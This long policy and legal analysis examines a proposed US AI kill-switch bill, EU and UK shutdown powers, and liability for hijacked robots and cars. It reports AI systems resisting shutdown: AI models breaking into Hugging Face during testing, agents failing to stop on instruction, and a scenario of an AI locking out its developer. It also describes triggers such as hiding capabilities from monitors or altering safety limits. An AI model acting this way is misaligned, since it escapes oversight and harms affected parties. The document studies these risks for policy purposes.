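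Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy replied that another study could only cause more delay. The bill can still go through the ordinary process, but a day earlier Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of their AI bills to advance.

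A developer left to make the decision may keep a dangerous system running, because it bears the cost of an unnecessary shutdown but perhaps not all the harm of carrying on. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $50 million in sales, and carrying on has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $200 million, so the company should shut the system down. But if it expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, carrying on costs it $20 million on average, and it does better by leaving the system running. Heavier liability would reduce this incentive, but it would do less to prevent honest mistakes, such as OpenAI's decision to let its evaluation continue after the June 2026 alert.

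### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has a sponsor from each party: Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. They introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the break-in public. The break-in therefore explains why the bill got attention, but it probably did not influence the bill's contents.

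The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an online service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, must update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. A future secretary could therefore expand the law to cover many more companies, or narrow it to very few, without a vote in Congress.

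Each company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The deadlines are tight, and oddly, the binding rules are due first, in 90 days, while the government has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down.

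The secretary could order a company to act only after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- the AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
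- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)

A company must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. If it receives an order, it must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check that it has, visiting the site if necessary. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no expiry date for the order.

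The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of its issue.

Ordinary violations carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just qualifies, with $500 million in annual revenue, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is less than four hours' revenue, so ignoring an order could be cheaper than obeying it. The secretary can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene, and few large companies would want to defy a court.

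### A hijacked model and a model under test

The bill is evidently aimed at systems that misbehave by themselves, but it would probably cover a hijacked model too. Suppose an intruder steals a utility's password to its AI agent and uses it to cause a blackout that costs $200 million. Neither the developer nor the utility intended that, so it counts as an incident. The attack might count even if someone prevented the blackout, because the agent was pursuing a goal that neither of them had chosen, and that part of the definition sets no minimum harm. The sensible response would be to suspend one account, which the bill allows.

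The answer is less clear if the culprit is a paying customer, because the bill does not define "operator". If the customer is the operator, an operator intended the attack, although the developer did not. The definition refers to conduct unintended by "a developer or operator", so lawyers could argue about whether it is enough that one of the two did not intend it. The bill also does not cover most of the machines that researchers have shown they can hijack. A humanoid robot running on a small model, for example, would fall well below the $100 million threshold.

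The July incident may not qualify, even though Lieu and Moran want the government to be able to order a shutdown in an incident like it, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

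That reading is plausible but not certain. Once the models had reached the internet and got into another company's systems, they were no longer in a controlled environment, so the break-in was not red-teaming. OpenAI could still call it "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. It could also argue that the law did not cover an unreleased model, because the model earned no revenue and had no outside users. The government would have an answer to each argument, but it would have to give those answers during an emergency.

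The exemption has a good purpose, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting it as an incident each time. Congress could keep that benefit while exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. It could also cover unreleased models at companies that already meet the revenue threshold.

### Vague triggers and weak review

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have not settled when a shutdown would be justified. The bill's text supports their objection. Its limits of ten deaths and $100 million are clear, but its other three triggers require no harm. Biyani and colleagues found that AI agents failed to stop when told to in 1.4% of their tests based on real developers' work. At that rate, a company whose agents received 100,000 such instructions a day would see 1,400 failures a day. A court might decide that ignoring an instruction is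 not interfering with it, or that stopping one agent is not shutting down the technology. Until a court does, an official who wanted a reason to act against a large AI company could probably find one.

How risky people find a government kill switch will depend on how much they trust the officials who control it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the Trump administration's control over when to use the switch as "the catch." Every later administration would have the same power.

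The sponsors reply that a law would give the government what Lieu calls a "clear authority and process" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). Without one, the government may improvise. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models with a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for the order was plausible but the facts were unclear. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. However, it would not repeal the export-control powers behind the June order, so officials could still use them if they found the new process inconvenient.

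Requiring a judge's approval first would protect better against abuse. American courts can move quickly, which weakens the usual objection that this would cause delay. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it, without hearing the other side, and the order normally lapses after 14 days. A four-hour delay in the July incident would have allowed roughly 940 more of the 17,000 events that Hugging Face recorded, if they were evenly spread over three days. That harm is real, but the delay is short compared with the three weeks that OpenAI took to recognise the problem. A judge and a secretary who has to consult two other departments would both be too slow to stop an attack that does its damage in ten minutes.

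A judge also probably couldn't contribute much in a few hours. The evidence would be technical and partly secret, and most of it would come from the government. Judges in that position tend to defer to officials.

Aviation law combines fast suspensions with outside review. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate at once. The airline then has 48 hours to seek a review of whether there really is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must answer within five days and can put the suspension on hold. The AI bill sets the same time limits but sends the company back to the secretary who issued the order. With almost no loss of speed, Congress could add an outside reviewer, or let an order take effect immediately and lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

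Companies and their users could also challenge a shutdown order on free speech grounds. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security. A company could argue that shutting down a chatbot silences both the company and the people who use it to write.

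Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies declined at that stage to hold that it does. The free-speech objection is weak when the government wants to stop an agent that is breaking into computers, because hacking does not express an opinion. It is stronger against the power to suspend accounts. After an incident, the secretary could order a company to suspend users the secretary had identified as likely to break the law or merely the company's terms of service, and those terms often restrict what people may write.

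CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects to the switch itself. It compares the bill to the 1990s encryption chip and says that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The comparison is only partly fair. Unlike with the Clipper chip, the government would hold no key under this bill, and the company's staff would carry out the order. Someone who hacked the department could forge an order but could not turn anything off directly. A hacker inside the company's computers could turn a system off, but most AI companies must already be able to cut off their own service.

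Supporters expect the bill to help the industry. One, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, calls it "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate", arguing that customers will trust agents that somebody can stop. That may be true of U.S. customers. The bill was still in committee in early September.

### California, Europe and Britain

California may matter as much as Congress, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom presented an expert panel's recommendations on making AI safer. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he promoted a kill switch for dangerous releases. Stopping a release is easier than stopping a model that hospitals and banks already use, but it does nothing about dangers that appear later. The recommendations have no legal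 force. An executive order, such as Newsom's N-9-26, can direct state agencies, but requiring private companies to install a switch would normally take a law.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Developers must design them so that the person overseeing the system can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This gives the power to shut the system down to its operator, who is usually the first to see that something is wrong. The rule was due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027.

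Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 to require the developer of a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and make any resulting promises binding. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest American penalty. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts only after the Commission has acted.

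On paper, the EU's power is stronger than the American bill, but it applies to products on a market and is not a means of stopping an attack in progress. It may also have the same gap as the bill, since OpenAI says the model behind the July break-in was internal and never on the market. The Next Web reports that even whether the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies is unsettled. Nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used Article 93, because its AI Office publishes nothing about such cases.

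In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May 2026 that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly reports that the head of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, supported it, arguing that Britain cannot be truly sovereign unless it can shut these systems down.

### Dependence on an American switch

Other countries have the opposite worry, that someone else will cut off their access. The June order against Anthropic showed that one American department could accidentally cut off users worldwide when it meant to cut off only foreigners. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to push back against talk of an American technology "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

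The AI Kill Switch Act would do little to reassure them. If the secretary shut down a model that a French hospital used, the developer would have to notify the hospital where practicable. The secretary would not have to consult or even warn the French government. A foreign user would depend on the American company to contest the order. Sobel's amendment would not help either, because a British power to shut down models could not keep an American model running.

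Congress could reduce the problem by requiring notice to allied governments and time to switch to a backup, except where delay would be dangerous. A cautious hospital would still want a second supplier, preferably in another country. It could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, which American officials could not switch off remotely.

### Models that anyone can copy

A dangerous open-weight model is hard to stop because the developer has published the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer can take down its own service and ask websites to remove the files, but it can't reach copies already downloaded. A thief who steals the weights of a closed model and runs them elsewhere creates the same problem. In either case, ordering the developer to shut the system down won't stop the copies it doesn't control.

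The bill barely deals with open-weight models. It covers companies that offer a model through an online service, so a developer that only publishes weights might fall outside it. A large cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model might be covered if it earned enough from the model, but a criminal with a rented server would not. Lieu argues that the bill is urgent because advanced closed-weight models "are already doing" unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Starting with closed models is reasonable, since a switch that works on the most capable commercial models is useful even if it works on nothing else. But strict rules for closed models alone could push some users towards open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

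The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario it compares to science fiction, in which an AI system changes the passwords on its own servers and locks its developer out. In that case, ordering the developer to shut the system down would achieve nothing unless someone could still cut the power or the network connection from outside.

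Whoever controls the hardware could stop some copies that a developer cannot. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid "operating license" to run, which Axios calls "the proposed ultimate kill switch". Whoever issued the licences could stop a stolen or downloaded model without its developer's help, if they knew which chips it was using. But they could also stop everything else on those chips, so the disputes over judges, foreign users and stolen keys would extend to computing in general. The plan would not cover older chips or those from makers that did not take part.

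## The view that the attacker alone should answer

When an attacker hacks a warehouse robot and drives it into a worker, only the attacker wants to hurt her. The robot's maker and the warehouse are victims too, since the maker may have to recall its robots and the warehouse loses the use of a machine. Making them pay for the worker's injuries forces one victim of a crime to compensate another.

Most people already think this way about older kinds of crime. If a burglar breaks a window and attacks somebody inside, few would blame the window's manufacturer. A software maker has a harder job than a window maker, because it has to find every flaw while an intruder needs only one. If the software maker had to pay after every successful hack, it would in effect be insuring its customers against crime.

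The weak point in this view is its claim that nobody else is to blame. The attacker's guilt is easy to show, but it doesn't rule out fault in others. If a bank guard falls asleep and robbers walk in, the robbers are fully guilty, but the guard has still done his job badly.

### Acting through an innocent agent

Someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. If a man gets a small child to pour poison into a drink, he is the murderer and the child is an innocent agent. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* gives the example of a smuggler who sends drugs by air without the airline's knowledge.

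US federal law has a similar rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Principals* (2011), a person who willfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they did it directly is punishable as a main offender. An official note to the law extends this to crimes committed through an "innocent agent or instrumentality". A hijacked robot is plainly an instrumentality, so a prosecutor would not have to show that it is an agent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aiding, Abetting, and the Like* (2014), the rule also covers people who act through unwitting human intermediaries, so it would reach a hacker who tricked an employee into starting the robot.

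In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the law professor Gabriel Hallevy applied the doctrine to machines, calling it perpetration via another. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022), in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy’s Models of Criminal Liability*, recount his two main examples. In one, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn the building down at night. In the other, an owner orders a servant robot to attack anyone who breaks into the house. The robot carries out the crime, but the programmer or owner has the guilty mind and is therefore the offender. Hallevy compares the robot to a burglar's screwdriver. The model fits a hijacker equally well, and some writers extend it to an outsider who makes a driverless car speed up by feeding it false inputs.

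Hallevy does not apply this model to crimes that nobody designed or ordered the machine to commit. Suppose an intruder tells a stolen AI agent to empty a hospital's bank account. To avoid detection, the agent shuts down the hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Hallevy handles such cases with a rule about accomplices, under which someone who plans one crime also answers for another that was its natural and probable consequence. In his example, someone programs a robot to rob a bank, and the robot kills a person who resists. He would sometimes punish the machine as well.

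Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the innocent-agent doctrine is unnecessary here. In German law it applies only to crimes committed through another human being, and today's machines have no will for an attacker to control. Kızılırmak would treat the robot as a weapon and its user as directly guilty, like someone who fires a gun.

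Which of them is right makes little difference to the hacker. Neither approach clears the maker, because the doctrine concerns the innocence of the robot, not that of the company that left its Bluetooth connection open. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam criticise Hallevy on this point. They imagine a driverless car whose hardware comes from a cut-price manufacturer with a record of violating safety rules. If the car killed someone, the manufacturer would escape liability under all of Hallevy's models.

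### When a crime relieves someone else of liability

If the injured worker sues for compensation, the maker can argue that the hack was a superseding cause. A Kentucky case from 1910 illustrates the traditional rule. Petrol had leaked from a derailed railway tank car, and a man struck a match and caused an explosion. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had only been lighting a cigar, but not, for the same carelessness, if he had meant to start a fire.

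American law has since become stricter with careless defendants. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law published in 1965, still lets people assume in ordinary circumstances that others will not commit crimes, but not when the risk of that crime is what made their conduct careless. A security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because its job was to keep burglars out.

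In 1970 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against a landlord in Washington, D.C. An intruder had attacked and robbed a tenant in a shared hallway. The landlord knew crime in the building was rising but had let security decline.

A robot maker is not a landlord or a security firm, so the worker must first show that it had a duty to guard against hackers. That depends largely on whether an attack was foreseeable. Duplechin, in *The Emerging Intersection of Products Liability, Cybersecurity, and Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the factors that the *Restatement* tells courts to weigh against the burden of taking precautions:

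- the known character and past conduct of the criminals
- the temptation or opportunity they had
- how serious the harm could be
- whether somebody else might take responsibility for preventing it

Duplechin, whose firm represents injured people, argues that carmakers do have such a duty. Hackers often attack companies, connected cars give them many ways in, and a hijacked car could kill. The remaining factor helps the maker more, because it can say it expected owners to install updates.

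After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines and security companies argued that they could not have foreseen the attacks, because no hijacker had deliberately flown an airliner into a building before. In 2003 a federal judge in New York ruled that they still had a duty of care, because a crash was a foreseeable danger of letting hijackers take control, even if nobody had predicted the exact method. He ruled that Boeing, which made the planes, had a similar duty. The wrongful-death cases later settled.

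In 1996, by contrast, a federal court in Oklahoma cleared makers of fertiliser and blasting caps of liability for the Oklahoma City bombing, holding that they were entitled to assume others would not commit such a crime. One way to reconcile the rulings is that airlines screen passengers to stop hijackers, whereas fertiliser is not a security measure. A robot's login is much more like passenger screening.

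Whether a hack was foreseeable also depends on how broadly the judge describes the crime. Everybody knows that criminals hack computers, so every hack is foreseeable under a broad description, but almost none is if the maker had to predict which intruder would use which flaw. Duplechin quotes a Kentucky court's complaint that "no area of tort law" has "generated more confusion" than superseding causes in product cases.

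### Why a published vulnerability matters

Once a researcher has published a flaw, the maker can hardly claim that an attack using it was unforeseeable, even if a judge describes the crime narrowly. If somebody stopped an American freight train by forging its radio signal, the industry would have to explain what it had done about the weakness since a researcher first reported it in 2012.

Publication also makes an attack more likely, because criminals can copy the method instead of inventing one. Suppose a fix costs $1 million and an attack would cause $50 million of harm. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, and a careful company might reasonably put off the fix. If published instructions raise the chance to one in ten, the expected harm is $5 million a year, and any delay is hard to defend.

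A flaw that researchers discover five years after a robot goes on sale does not prove that the original design was careless. The worker would have a better case if the maker knew about the flaw and did not fix it.

If liability depended only on whether a flaw had been published, makers would have a reason to threaten researchers or to avoid looking for flaws. Negligence law limits that problem because courts consider what a careful maker should have known as well as what this one knew.

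### Car owners who sued before anyone was hurt

In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek sat at home and took over a Jeep Cherokee that the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving at 70 mph near St Louis. They turned up the radio and switched on the wipers, then cut the transmission so that the accelerator stopped working. Greenberg had agreed to the experiment, but the drivers behind him had not. Miller and Valasek estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable. Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled 1.4 million.

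Owners sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman, which had designed the entertainment system that the researchers exploited. To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a real injury or face a substantial risk of one. In 2016 the judge in *Flynn v. FCA* rejected the owners' claim that the risk and fear of a hack gave them standing, because no criminal had ever hacked the system and hurt anyone.

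The owners also claimed that they had overpaid for cars with a hidden flaw. This claim lasted longer, and in 2018 the judge let it proceed on behalf of buyers in three states. It covered about 220,000 drivers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Theoretical Injury Won't Hack It*. An appeals court ended the case in 2022 because the owners had produced no evidence that they overpaid, as Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022) explains. Regulators had found that the free software update fixed the flaw.

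In *Cahen v. Toyota*, car owners sued Toyota and other carmakers over computer networks that they said hackers could enter. The trial judge dismissed the case. According to Courthouse News, he pointed out that federal rules required such a network in every car made after 2008, so potentially any owner of such a car could have made the same complaint. The Ninth Circuit (2017) noted that on appeal the owners seemed to drop the argument that the risk itself had injured them. They argued only that they had overpaid, and lost again.

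Carmakers won both cases, but the rulings do little to support the view that only the attacker should answer. Neither case involved an attacker, and the courts did not decide whether the makers had been careless. A worker whose leg was broken by a hijacked robot could easily show a real injury.

### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Lawsuits over stolen cars are a better test, because they followed thousands of real crimes. From 2011 to 2022, Hyundai and Kia sold cars in the United States without engine immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting unless the right electronic key is present. Almost all other new cars had them, including the same models in Canada and Europe, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, from the California Attorney General's Office. Starting in late 2020, teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" posted videos showing how to steal the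 cars, in effect publishing a vulnerability. A wave of thefts and crashes followed.

Cities sued Hyundai and Kia for negligence to recover what the thefts had cost them. Hyundai replied that the cities were trying to impose "a duty to the world" (Eslinger, 2025, *'There Is No Duty To The World,' Hyundai Tells 9th Circ*). On 20 June 2025 a divided federal appeals court let claims by cities in Ohio and Wisconsin continue. It held that the cities had sufficiently alleged that the companies owed them a duty of ordinary care and had been negligent (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims*). That August the court declined to rehear the case with a larger panel.

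The result depends partly on state law. The appeals court asked New York's highest court whether carmakers owe cities a duty to design cars that are hard to steal (ArentFox Schiff, *Ninth Circuit Seeks New York Court of Appeals’ Guidance*). Earlier in June 2025, a trial court had found that Ohio's product liability law barred negligence claims by five Ohio cities (Patti, 2025, *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*). A carmaker can therefore win on other grounds even if a thief's crime does not excuse it from liability.

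Insurers and owners also sued. A judge let the insurers' claims go ahead in 2023, and in January 2026 the appeals court upheld a $145 million settlement with owners, according to Clough's *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement* (2026). In December 2025 the companies also agreed with a group of states to add anti-theft hardware to the cars for free, which they estimated could cost more than $500 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

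These cases are strong evidence that American courts will not always hold the criminal solely responsible for a crime, but weaker evidence that makers will lose at trial. The June 2025 appeal ruling decided only that the claims could continue, and companies often settle without admitting fault. The facts were also unusually bad for Hyundai and Kia, which had left out a standard device that they fitted elsewhere. A robot maker whose well-protected software was breached by a new kind of attack would have a much better defence.

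### Attackers who cannot be caught or cannot pay

In practice, holding only the attacker responsible may leave the victim with nothing, because the attacker might be anonymous or live abroad. Someone who hijacks a robot over the internet could be anywhere. Police did arrest suspects after the Texas car attack and the Polish train stoppages, but the Texas suspect had used a former colleague's account and the Polish attack needed a radio within range. Duplechin similarly suggests that hackers who have to be near a car may be easier to identify.

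Even an identified attacker may be impossible to prosecute or sue. American prosecutors charged a Russian over the Triton malware, but Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Suing a government is also difficult, because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a case against Ethiopia brought by an American who said its agents had infected his home computer in Maryland with spyware. The court ruled that the exception for injuries did not apply because part of the wrongdoing had happened abroad.

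Many attackers also have little money, and liability insurance normally excludes harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. If the injured worker wins a $2 million judgment against a teenager who has $10,000, she will collect 0.5 per cent of it.

Defenders of the attacker-only view can reply that a hacker's escape or inability to pay does not make anyone else blameworthy. Whether a robot was well or carelessly designed does not depend on whether the hacker is caught or has money. Making a company pay only because it is the one defendant with money would be unfair.

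That reply is correct about blame, but it leaves the worker with the loss, although she probably had less chance than anyone to prevent the attack. Her need is a good reason for somebody, though not necessarily the maker, to compensate her. Taxpayers could do it, as they did after 11 September, when a federal fund paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. The case for holding the maker liable has to rest on something the maker did or could have done, such as fixing the vulnerability in every robot with one update.

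## The view that the designer should answer for foreseeable hacks

A robot's designer decides how the robot checks who is giving it orders, whether it has a separate cut-off and how long it receives updates. People who would hold the designer liable for a hijacking, even though it did not want anyone to get hurt, argue that it knows the weaknesses best, can fix them most cheaply and can spread the cost of any harm.

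The designer has the source code, the test results and the emails from researchers. Miller and Valasek shared their work on the Jeep with Fiat Chrysler for about nine months before publishing it, while the car's owners knew nothing about it. Buyers usually can't inspect a machine's software, and people who only work beside the machine are even less able to.

One repair by the designer can protect every machine it has sold. Suppose a robot maker could close a security hole for $500,000, while each of its 2,000 customers would have to pay a consultant $5,000 to find and block it. It would cost $10 million for all the customers to do this, and some would not do it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

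The argument about spreading costs is weaker. A $2 million injury could ruin a worker, but the maker could cover it by adding only $20 to the price of each of 100,000 robots. But health and disability insurance also spread losses, often with much smaller legal bills. The better reason to hold the maker liable rather than rely on insurance is that the maker can change the robot.

Software companies have mostly avoided this kind of liability by disclaiming it in their licence terms. In March 2023 the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy proposed a law to stop this, but Congress did not pass one. Licence terms bind the customer who accepts them but generally not a stranger the product injures, so the warehouse worker could still sue.

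### When a missing failsafe is a defect

American courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works well for a robot that accepts commands from anyone within Bluetooth range, since few buyers would expect that. It is much less useful for deciding whether a car's brake controller should verify messages from the entertainment system, because most drivers don't know the two can communicate. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. The test could also let manufacturers escape liability for bad security, because people who regularly read about hacked robots may come to expect it.

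The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In most states that use it, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California's rule is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can use either this test or one based on consumer expectations. If a plaintiff uses the risk-utility test and shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Barker had been operating a loader on a building site, and argued that it should have had safety devices such as a roll bar and stabilizing outriggers.

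A missing failsafe is a defect if the maker could have fitted one when it sold the machine, and if the failsafe would have prevented or reduced the injury without costing too much or creating dangers of its own. The Therac-25 looks indefensible on those criteria, because AECL's earlier machine had the protective circuits that the newer one lacked. A device that cut a car's engine on a motorway at the first sign of hacking would be harder to defend as a safer alternative.

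A failsafe can also be badly placed, so that it fails along with the system it guards. In 2007 a Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in 2013, the software expert Michael Barr testified that one software task both controlled the throttle and ran several of the failsafes, so a single fault could open the throttle and disable the protection. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. Toyota blamed the driver, and a NASA study in 2011 had found no electronic cause for such accidents, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened in that car. But it shows that a jury can understand the argument that failsafes should be independent of the systems they guard, and can find against a company because of it. The case didn't involve a hacker, but the same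 flaw would make an attack easier.

### What a precaution is worth

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the barge's owner had been careless depended on three quantities: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is careless if:

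B < P × L

Suppose a carmaker could fit an independent cut-off, which slows the car and then disconnects its motor whatever the main computer does, for $40 per vehicle. All the figures in this example are illustrative. For 100,000 vehicles the cut-offs would cost $4 million. If there is a 1% chance over the vehicles' lifetime of an attack that causes $1 billion of harm, and the cut-offs would prevent it, they are worth:

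0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

The carmaker would be careless to leave them out. But the answer changes easily:

| Assumption | Cost of cut-offs | Expected loss they prevent | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $4 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Chance of attack is 0.1% | $4 million | $1 million | No |
| Chance is 0.1% but the loss is $5 billion | $4 million | $5 million | Yes |
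| Cut-offs stop only 30% of attacks | $4 million | $3 million | No |
| A software fix has already cut the chance to 0.3% | $4 million | $3 million | No |

If a mass attack on cars would cause a loss of $1 billion, the result reverses when the probability of an attack reaches 0.4%. Nobody can measure that probability so precisely, because there has never been a mass attack on cars.

Suppose the carmaker's expert puts the chance at 0.05% and the victims' expert puts it at 2%. A jury that believed the first would value the cut-offs at $500,000, and one that believed the second would value them at $20 million. A jury that found the two equally credible should average the estimates, which gives about 1% and a value of about $10 million. Because the possible loss is so large compared with the cost of the cut-offs, leaving them out would be reasonable only if the jury thought the higher estimate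 less than 18% likely to be right.

Jurors know that the attack happened, which makes it look more likely than it did beforehand, and a carmaker can reasonably fear that this will count against it after a hack. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in 1995 with a story about a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Among people who judged the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not paying.

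Companies also take a risk when they write such calculations down. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors after a fuel-tank fire. The jurors had seen a memo in which an engineer valued deaths in burning cars at $200,000 each. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. Designers who use the formula must compare costs with lives, and juries sometimes punish them for doing so, particularly if the value they put on a life was low.

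### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so a robot in use before then stays under the old rules. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

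The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or on a remote server. An AI system's developer is therefore a manufacturer, and a company that supplies faulty software for somebody else's robot can be liable alongside the robot's maker. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 the Florida judge in the Character Technologies case allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app, but other courts have often treated software as a service or as information.

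A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety, and the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. This test resembles the American consumer expectations test, but it depends on what the public is *entitled* to expect, so an industry can't lower the standard just by getting people used to bad security.

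Under the 1985 rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a security update, that was within its control. If the maker supplied an update and the owner didn't install it, the lack of that update is normally outside the maker's control. The warehouse robot is a harder case. Its maker had released a fix, but the robot accepted orders from strangers on the day it left the factory, so the worker could argue that it was defective all along. Courts will have to decide how much the ignored fix matters.

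Hacking victims have an obvious problem with proof, because the evidence is in the maker's code and records. If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose that evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

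If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but it will struggle if it kept no records. With good records, it could show, for example, that the intruder used a password stolen from the warehouse and not a flaw in the robot.

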